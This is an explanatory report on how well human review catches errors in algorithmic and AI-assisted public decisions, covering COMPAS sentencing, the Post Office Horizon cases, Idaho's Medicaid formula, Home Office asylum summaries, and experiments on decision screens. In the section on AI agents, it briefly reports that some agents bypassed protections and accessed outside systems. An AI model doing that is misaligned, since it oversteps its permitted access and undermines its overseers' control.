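Defenders of these laws can answer that even a poor check will stop some mistakes. Michigan's figures seem to support them, since the agency later reversed a much smaller share of the fraud findings that involved staff than of those MiDAS made alone. An official can also notice things the designers didn't plan for, and can complain to superiors, as Colleen Taylor did about Robodebt.

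Whether a check reduces mistakes depends on two rates as well as on the software. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that officials catch, and f the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly override. The check helps if

c × w > f × (1 − w)

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Officials who catch 22% of the errors, like the overworked official in the earlier example, correct 22 decisions. They do more good than harm only if they wrongly override fewer than 22 of the 900 correct recommendations, or about 2.4%. Officials who override at random make things worse whenever the software is right more than half the time. The answer therefore holds for only some checks, and as the software improves, officials can override fewer correct recommendations before they do more harm than good.

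A purely nominal review changes no decisions, so c and f are both zero. It can be worse than no review if it removes a legal right. Suppose the 100 people with wrong decisions would have had a right to human intervention under Article 22, and five would have used it successfully. If an official's click to approve each decision takes it outside the article, those five mistakes also go uncorrected. The loss is smaller where people can appeal anyway, as benefits claimants usually can.

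The answer also assumes that the agency would use the same software with or without the check. If the agency would have bought a fraud model anyway, caseworkers who catch 22% of its errors prevent 22 of the 100 mistakes. But if councillors approve the model only because they have heard that a caseworker will examine every case, the promise of review is partly responsible for the 78 mistakes the caseworkers miss.

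Green would keep the human decision-maker but require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that their staff can oversee it. None of the laws described here expressly requires an agency to measure how many of the software's mistakes its officials catch, or how many correct software recommendations they wrongly override.

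## Who has to prove the machine wrong in court and on appeal

If no law makes an agency measure its software's mistakes, the people affected may have to prove them. Eric Loomis tried to do so in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

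### What Loomis could check

Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not tell whether the scores were accurate. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his history, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times). He could not see how COMPAS weighed those answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. If police had arrested him only ten times, he could have proved the answer wrong but could not have shown whether the correct one would have lowered his score. He could have worked that out with the PSA, because its points are public.

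The court upheld the sentence. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the answers, that he and the judge had seen the same report, and that he could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

The burden of proof made the challenge harder, because a defendant in Wisconsin who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The rules that keep unreliable expert evidence out of a trial do not apply at sentencing, so prosecutors did not have to show that COMPAS met them. Wisconsin also had no completed study of how well COMPAS predicted reoffending in the state. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

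### Warnings to the judge

The Wisconsin justices did set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the developer keeps the weights secret;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin;
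- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- it needs constant monitoring and updating as populations change.

The court added that the scores describe groups, not individuals, and that the developer did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review doubted that the warnings would make judges more sceptical. They do not indicate how serious each problem is, and few judges can assess that themselves. A judge who reads that the tool may overstate the risk for a Black defendant who scored 8 cannot tell whether 7 or 4 would be fairer. Judges also face pressure to use such tools. The law journal article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure.

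These predictions about how judges will behave could be wrong, but the studies Green cites, in which people still showed automation bias after training, give some reason to believe them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wanted more than a warning. She wrote that judges who consider a risk tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. She also noted that the justices themselves had struggled to find out how COMPAS worked.

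### The presumption behind the Horizon prosecutions

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required whoever relied on the computer to show that nobody had used it improperly, that it was operating properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected its output, as Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice.

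In theory, a defendant has to meet only a low threshold to displace the presumption, after which the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable, as Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable*. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have the necessary evidence without access to the system.

Horizon, the accounting software used in Post Office branches, shows why access to records matters. If Horizon reported that a branch should have £20,000 more than was in its till and safe, the Post Office could itself prosecute the subpostmaster who ran the branch, using Horizon's figures as evidence. The subpostmaster could say that no money was missing, but needed something more specific to cast doubt on the software, such as a record of the same error at another branch. The Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, held those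 records.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for information about its faults and received only some of it. A jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton for about £26,000. He represented himself and lost, and the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

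Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that there were more than 700 Horizon convictions and that the Post Office had supported the repeal of section 69. In 2019, after 555 claimants sued together and obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Legal and funding costs took most of the claimants' £58 million settlement. Few people accused of theft could have paid for such a case alone.

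Sources disagree about how far the presumption caused these convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a page on the Post Office Scandal website, says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption can stop someone from misleading a court.

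A presumption can matter even if nobody mentions it, because it spares prosecutors from preparing evidence. But section 69 might not have protected Misra. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. The Post Office could probably have found an employee to say the same about Horizon. Like a nominal review, such evidence would have met the requirement without testing the software.

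### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. The main objection to a change is that almost every prosecution now uses some computer evidence, and trials would take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every telephone and till was working. The ministry therefore suggested distinguishing ordinary digital evidence, such as text messages, from evidence that software generates. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, proposed putting the burden on the prosecution, with three levels of scrutiny.

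In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, then withdrew the proposal. The following month she offered a milder version, also published by Parallel Parliament. It would let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the practical objection, because prosecutors would not have to prove the reliability of an undisputed text message. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said that France, Germany and India have stricter rules on computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

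Chakrabarti withdrew this version too, because the minister preferred to change the rules of court procedure. Arbuthnot said changing the rules would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament.

According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the committee, which writes these rules, worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. It approved a narrower change, meant to make people comply with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence, and ministers were to consult the peers about it. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the hearsay rules, where this change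 belongs.

The Post Office was opposing the first appeal involving Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. The case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the convicted woman had died. Lloyd (2026) reported in *Post Office scandal* that 87% of Horizon compensation claims had been settled by October.

American federal courts have a related gap. A human expert's opinion must pass a reliability test, but a party can sometimes offer a machine's output without calling an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. In May 2026 the committee revised the proposal and postponed it for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). Such a rule would not have helped Loomis, whose complaint was about sentencing.

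### What disclosure proved in Idaho

Benefits claimants in Idaho had much more success in court than Loomis did, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state used a formula to set individual care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Around 2011, many of them learned that the state had cut their budgets, some by 20% or 30%. When they asked how it had calculated the new figures, the state refused to say, claiming that the formula was a trade secret.

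The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued on their behalf in 2012, and a federal judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. In an interview that the ACLU published in 2017, its Idaho legal director, Richard Eppink, described what his team then found.

The formula was in an Excel spreadsheet, so the claimants' experts could test it, and they concluded that its statistical structure was unsound. The state had built the formula from records of past spending, but had thrown out about two-thirds of them because they contained data-entry errors or made no sense. The remaining third might not have represented the people whose budgets the formula was setting. The state's own tests had also found differences between parts of Idaho that the state could not explain.

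None of this would have come out at a hearing where a claimant argued only that she needed more care, because she could have described her own needs but not shown that the formula was unreliable for everyone. In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the budget system violated the claimants' right to due process. The state's notices had also failed to explain the cuts properly, and many claimants could not manage an appeal without help. Under a settlement the following year, the state agreed to develop a new system.

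Two differences from Loomis's case helped the claimants. They were suing the state, which owned the formula, whereas Northpointe was not a party to Loomis's appeal. They also sued as a class, so one set of experts could help thousands of people. Even so, it took them four years to get that ruling.

### Trade secrets and fraud criteria

There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A company that has spent years developing a model may not want competitors to copy it, and may stop selling to governments that publish it. Agencies that look for fraud have a stronger argument. If software flags benefit claims that share a bank account, a gang that learns this can open more accounts. The agency then misses the gang and may spend its time investigating families who share an account for ordinary reasons.

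This argument depends on what people can change. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as strategic behaviour that gets someone a good result they do not deserve. A defendant who knows that missed court dates add points cannot erase those already on record. If the points encourage him to attend the next hearing, that is what the court wants. Secrecy protects the bank-account rule much more than it would protect the PSA's points.

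Cofone and Strandburg also warn that an agency or company may claim secrecy to hide poor work. They argue that the public should treat these organisations as agents that are supposed to act for it but have their own interests. Publishing error rates tells a fraudster almost nothing about how to avoid detection. If the errors fall mostly on one side, or much more heavily on one group, they would presume that the organisation must disclose more unless it can justify secrecy. Their presumption would start from evidence that the organisation can produce itself, whereas English courts presume that the computer was working properly until the defendant finds evidence against it.

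Disclosure can also be partial. An agency could publish its error rates, give a claimant the reasons for the decision in their case, and show the full model only to a court's expert. The EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled in 2025 that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected may see.

A court can also let a formula stay secret but stop the agency from relying on it. Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers, and those with low ratings could lose their jobs. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they could not check their scores. He reasoned that if the secrecy made the process unfair, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy, not to make the company publish its formula.

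In 2020, a Dutch court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. The state had refused to reveal the system's risk model, partly because people might adapt their behaviour. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it struck down the law behind SyRI as a breach of the right to private life because it was too hard for anyone to verify how the system worked. Without that information, the judges could not check whether SyRI discriminated.

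Secrecy is easiest to defend when software only chooses whom to investigate and an official then looks at real evidence. Once an agency stops someone's benefit, that person needs to know the facts and rules behind the decision to challenge it.

### Why few appeals means little correction

An appeal can correct a mistake only if someone files it. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that private Medicare Advantage plans refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed, or about 9.6% of all refusals. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

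Nobody knows how many of the other 883 refusals were wrong. The table covers four possibilities. In all of them, every reversal counts as a corrected mistake and every failed appeal as a correct refusal.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Mistakes left in place | Share of all mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | 177 | 35% |
| 50% | 442 | 18% |
| 81.7% | 721 | 12% |

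The first row is unlikely, because illness, cost or confusing letters can stop people with good cases from appealing. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a missing document, so the original refusal may have been reasonable. Appeals are much rarer in some other systems. KFF found that people with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023.

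Mistakes accumulate if an agency corrects the decisions that people successfully appeal but leaves the software alone. Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 refusals a year and 1,000 are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly refused people appeal, the rate Cigna expected for its PxDx denials, and 80% of them win, the agency corrects 40 mistakes a year and leaves 960, or 2,880 over three years. Counting only successful appeals would put the error rate at 0.4% instead of 10%, so the count, like a low override rate, would make the software look better than it is.

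The agency may also have little financial reason to look further. If each wrong refusal saves it $1,000, the 1,000 mistakes save $1 million a year. If each lost appeal costs it that $1,000 plus $3,000 in staff and legal time, the 40 lost appeals cost $160,000.

A few appeals can still correct many mistakes if someone treats them as evidence about the software. If forty people win for the same reason, the software probably has a faulty rule, and the agency can search its records for everyone else the rule affected. The department that ran Robodebt did not do this when it lost at the tribunal. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed its automated fraud findings without waiting for each person to appeal.

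## When a language model prepares the case file

An agency might use a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to summarise evidence, search guidance or draft reasons. The people affected then have no score to dispute, as Eric Loomis had, and no formula, as the claimants in Idaho had. If the model makes no recommendation, officials have nothing to override and the agency has no override rate to report. But leaving something out of a summary can still determine the outcome of a case.

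### How a fact drops out of the file

In a hypothetical asylum claim, a woman's interview transcript runs to 50 pages, mostly about her family's politics. On page 38 she says that police came to her brother's flat and asked for her by name. A language model condenses the transcript to one page. The summary accurately records that she fears going home because her relatives belong to an opposition party, but it omits the police visit.

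The caseworker reads the summary, then skims the transcript for passages that support it. A second tool searches the government's country guidance and reports that relatives of party members are usually safe unless the authorities are looking for them personally. The caseworker, or a model drafting the letter, writes that the claimant has given no sign of this, and refuses the claim.

The summary led the caseworker to read the transcript for party politics, which made the police visit easy to miss. From that point, each document agreed with the one before it, so a manager comparing the refusal letter with the summary would have found nothing wrong. A false statement would have been easier to catch, because anyone who doubted it could have checked it against the transcript.

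Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that only someone who already knows what should be there can spot an omission. In an asylum case, that person is the claimant, who can correct the interview record but never sees the summary. The refusal letter might alert her to the gap, but she would then have to appeal.

### What the Home Office tested

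The UK Home Office uses both kinds of tool. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the claimant's country. Both use OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. The Home Office tested the tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

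| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Trial period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who would keep using it | 65% of 26 | 54% of 39 |

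Reviewers sampled decisions made with and without each tool and found that a similar proportion met the department's standards. But technical specialists had read every interview summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore could not show how often caseworkers would catch a bad summary themselves.

The trials had other weaknesses, most of which the Home Office acknowledged. It chose the offices because they were available, relied on caseworkers to record their own times, and had too few cases to test fully whether the summaries affected some groups of claimants differently. It did not state how many decisions the reviewers sampled. The often-quoted finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries seems to represent six people.

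None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker who never learned about the police visit would not know that the summary had affected the outcome.

Ministers have said that the summaries save 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read everything. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the then minister Alex Norris told an MP that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. But the 23 minutes came from reviewing transcripts, where the time spent fell by 32%, from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript.

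The figures may also have a less worrying explanation. Caseworkers told the Home Office that the summary worked as a refresher, and someone returning to a transcript they have already read may not need to reread all of it. The evaluation does not report how much of each transcript people read with and without a summary, so the figures fit either explanation.

The summaries also lacked references to the pages they drew on. The designers left out the references to keep the trial version simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. A caseworker who doubted one sentence might have had to search 50 pages to check it.

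The policy search tool was designed so that caseworkers would still have to open the full country guidance. Caseworkers reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. But a search can also omit relevant guidance, and a caseworker who receives a clear answer about party members' relatives has little reason to look for a different section about people the police have sought.

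### What happened after the trials

The Home Office gave the policy search tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. It had recommended a full evaluation after deployment but has released only partial figures, mostly in reply to MPs and freedom of information requests. From April to July 2026, its specialists checked 203 summaries, and 45 (22%) failed. Of the 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed again (15% of the 203). The checks covered about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

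Open Rights Group contrasts these figures with the 9% in the trial, but the specialists may have applied different standards. According to Illingworth, who quotes the department's description of its marking form, a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts. A poor relevance score alone cannot fail a summary, so the one in the invented example might well pass.

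Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the 15% failure rate in the specialists' sample was typical and every case had a summary, about 10,000 summaries would have been faulty in that time. Many caseworkers may have noticed a fault and relied on the transcript without reporting it, but seven reports are almost no evidence that people are catching the mistakes.

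Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers also do not have to compare the summary with the transcript. This does not contradict the minister, since a caseworker can read the transcript without checking the summary against it. Quality reviewers ask whether the caseworker considered all the evidence, but Illingworth reports that this check does not cover the summary.

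The policy search tool gets even less scrutiny. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

It is also unclear whether the time the tools save on transcripts has sped up the system. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain both changes, so they do not show that the summaries caused the slowdown.

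A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, although caseworkers might then check less.

The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make every decision and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy. It has promised to publish updated evaluations. WIRED reported in October that the borders inspector was considering an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

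The Home Office still does not tell claimants that AI has summarised their interviews. In March 2026, lawyers commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group argued in *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* that denying claimants the chance to correct these summaries could breach data protection law. No court has endorsed that opinion.

### When the model drafts the reasons

A model can also take over the writing. Open Rights Group argues in *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* that officers summarise a case partly to put their own thoughts in order. An officer who has to explain why a claimant is not at risk may discover while writing that the evidence does not support that conclusion. An officer editing a model's fluent draft can miss this because the explanation already looks complete.

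Gizmodo reported in 2024 that Nevada's unemployment agency had hired Google to build a system that would read the transcripts of appeal hearings and propose a ruling for a human referee to review. The agency expected a draft to take about five minutes instead of several hours. Much of the time saved would be lost if the referee checked the draft against the whole transcript.

The argument for AI summaries is strongest where nobody could read all the evidence. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* puts the average fraud case at more than four million documents. The department plans to let police use AI to sort and summarise such material, and hopes to extend the summaries to all forces in 2027. Without AI, police would often have to rely on a hurried human summary. But prosecutors must give the defence any material that could help it, and a defence lawyer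 is unlikely to ask for a document that neither the police nor the software has flagged.

### Invented sources in official decisions

Language models also make things up. The judiciary's guidance for judges in England and Wales calls such errors hallucinations and defines them as incorrect or misleading results, as the barrister Matthew Lee notes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*. Most known British examples come from people appearing before courts, not from the courts themselves. When Lee had counted 38 decisions involving invented material, 21 concerned people without a lawyer and 10 concerned lawyers. By October 2026 the count had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

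The Home Office may have produced one too. It refused a Moroccan woman's asylum claim in a letter citing a country policy note that supposedly showed Morocco could protect her. An Upper Tribunal judge could not find the note, and the Home Office's own country policy team could not confirm that it existed. The judge concluded that it probably never had, and that the letter bore "hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", according to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*. Nobody has established which tool the caseworker used, if any. The problem came to light only when the case reached a judge, though a caseworker who tried to open the note would have found it in minutes.

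Courts have issued rulings with the same fault. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and universities. His order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements that nobody had filed. The state's lawyers noticed and asked the court to explain. Wingate replaced the order and at first blamed clerical errors.

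That October, Wingate explained in a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley published that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help write a draft, and that the court had issued it before anyone completed the usual checks. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion the same summer after lawyers found invented quotations in it. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. In both cases the parties' lawyers were able to find the errors because they knew the record and could look up the citations.

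### Guidance for judges

The October 2025 edition of the guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It says AI is potentially useful for summarising, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research whose results the judge cannot verify independently. Interim guidance from July 2025 for American federal courts similarly tells staff to verify AI output and warns against handing the core work of judging to AI.

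This advice works well for citations. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, said in a 2025 lecture quoted by Lee that invented cases can at least "be spotted". A judge can look up ten citations in an afternoon. But to check that a summary omits nothing important, the judge has to read everything it summarises, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save. A busy judge will probably check only what is on the page, so the guidance protects people better against invented cases than against missing evidence.

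The Upper Tribunal's form for starting a judicial review now requires lawyers to sign a statement that every authority they cite exists, can be found from the citation and supports their point, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools*. Lawyers who sign falsely can expect the tribunal to report them to their regulator. The requirement would not have caught the missing Moroccan policy note, because it does not apply to the caseworkers who write refusal letters.

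### What AI developers ask of their customers

Developers also set conditions on how their models are used. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include law, insurance, migration, law enforcement and essential government services, which presumably include benefits.

Anthropic's policy, as of September 2025, is stricter on some points. It bars customers from using the company's models to make parole or sentencing decisions. In fields such as law and insurance, customers must have a qualified professional review advice or decisions before they become final, and must disclose that they used AI. But these two requirements apply only to products that consumers interact with directly, so they probably wouldn't cover a summary that only a caseworker reads.

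Neither policy specifies how thorough a review must be. An asylum system in which caseworkers sign every decision after reading only the summary would satisfy OpenAI's rule, which covers who decides but not what they must read.

The developers also have few ways to check. They can look for misuse in the text that customers send to a model and in its answers, although some business customers' contracts limit how much of this they keep. They might see from this text that an agency was asking a model to accept or refuse claims outright, but not whether a caseworker opened the transcript afterwards, because that happens on the agency's own computers. The Home Office gets GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service, so OpenAI is even further removed from how caseworkers use it. In practice, the customer certifies its own human review unless a regulator, court or inspector investigates.

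### Human approval for AI agents

Agencies could soon combine these tools in an AI agent. An agent is a system, usually based on a language model, that can use other software and carry out several steps towards a goal. In an asylum case, it might collect the documents, summarise the interview, search the country guidance and draft the letter, leaving a caseworker to approve the result.

On 8 October 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, issued a call for evidence on how organisations manage the risks of AI agents. It contains 45 questions, according to National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026). Legal 500 reports that the regulator cites human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging way to control agents, along with limits on the data and tools they can use. In its announcement, the ICO also confirmed that it had contacted OpenAI,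 Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and accessed outside systems.

An approval step helps most when the action itself is dangerous, such as deleting a record or stopping a payment. It is less useful against omissions. A caseworker would have to approve a refusal letter because sending one is plainly high-risk, but few organisations would make an agent ask permission to condense page 38 of a transcript, which looks like routine preparation. The police visit would therefore already be missing from the summary when the caseworker reviewed the letter.

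The regulator seems aware of this. It expects organisations to assess the whole chain of steps, and warns that human input at one point is not necessarily meaningful involvement in the outcome. It also wants them to keep logs that let them reconstruct what an agent did. A log could show that the agent opened the full transcript and passed on a summary that omitted the police visit, but someone would need a reason to look. The call for evidence closed in November, and the regulator plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, according to Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*.

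## Designing the screen and the order of work

In the invented asylum claim, the caseworker read the summary before the transcript. Reading the transcript first would have given the caseworker a better chance of noticing the police visit, but would have saved little time. Any agency that gives officials software has to choose what those officials see, in what order, and in which cases. Most experiments on these choices date from 2019 to 2023, and many used online workers instead of officials. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers newer AI and includes one large experiment with professionals making real decisions.

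### When a person and software do better together

A screen can help officials perform better than they would alone but still worse than the software would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. The study measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances divided by the usual spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

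The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One earlier study used the same screen for different tasks and got both results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
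| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If this holds for bail, a tool will help most where judges already predict well, and a better screen may not be enough elsewhere.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though the second figure is based on only 171 comparisons. The update leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it is more relevant to tools like the Home Office's summaries than to bail scores.

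### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

One way to protect an official's judgement is to ask for a decision or an estimate before showing the score. The official may then change the answer. Asking first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this in March 2019 with online workers. In one version, 1,156 people read short profiles of real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again. In the other, 732 people estimated whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each participant judged 40 cases and earned a bonus for accuracy, which the researchers measured with the Brier score:

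Score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who estimates 30% for a defendant who then behaves well scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. An estimate of 50% always scores 0.75.

| What participants saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The prediction, after giving their own estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
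| The prediction, then the true outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *Algorithm alone* | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did best when they gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's prediction, although the improvement was small and no method matched the algorithm. Much of the benefit came from practice. Participants' first estimates, made before they saw the prediction for that case, already averaged 0.772. They seem to have learned from the predictions they saw for earlier defendants, and an experienced judge might have less to learn.

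The procedure also reduced racial bias. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) had proposed the term "algorithm-in-the-loop" for settings where software informs a person's decision. It had also found that people respond differently to the same tool depending on the defendant's race. In the later experiment, when the algorithm's prediction was higher than people's usual estimate, participants moved 50% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Among participants who gave their own estimate first, that 38-point gap fell to 7 points.

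An agency that records first estimates can also measure how much the score changes each decision:

Influence = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (score − first estimate)

If a judge starts at 30%, sees a score of 50% and ends at 40%, the influence is 0.5. If the agency records only the final 40%, it cannot tell whether the judge moved towards the score or away from it.

The main drawback is that deciding twice takes time, and an official with 60 cases a day may type a guess just to reach the next screen. People may also stick with a wrong first view. In Douglas County, Colorado, where child protection teams were supposed to discuss each report before seeing its score, a high score rarely changed their decision. That is good if the teams judge better than the software, but bad in a place like the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than their tool.

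### Making people stop and think

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Two other groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one group had no AI.

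The 199 participants were online workers. For each photographed meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. The simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

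The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals. The three designs did not differ significantly, so a simple delay may work about as well as recording an answer. Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad suggestions. An agency that chose the screen its staff liked best could therefore pick one that leads them to miss more errors.

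### Why more overrides may not mean better decisions

Overall accuracy was almost the same whether people saw the suggestion at once or used a forcing design, as the bottom row of that table shows. The averages imply that people made to think first also rejected more good suggestions. If 25 of 100 meals had a wrong suggestion, people who saw the suggestion at once would get about 2 of those 25 right and 54 of the other 75. People made to think first would get about 7 and 50, which is five more right answers where the suggestion was wrong and four fewer where it was right.

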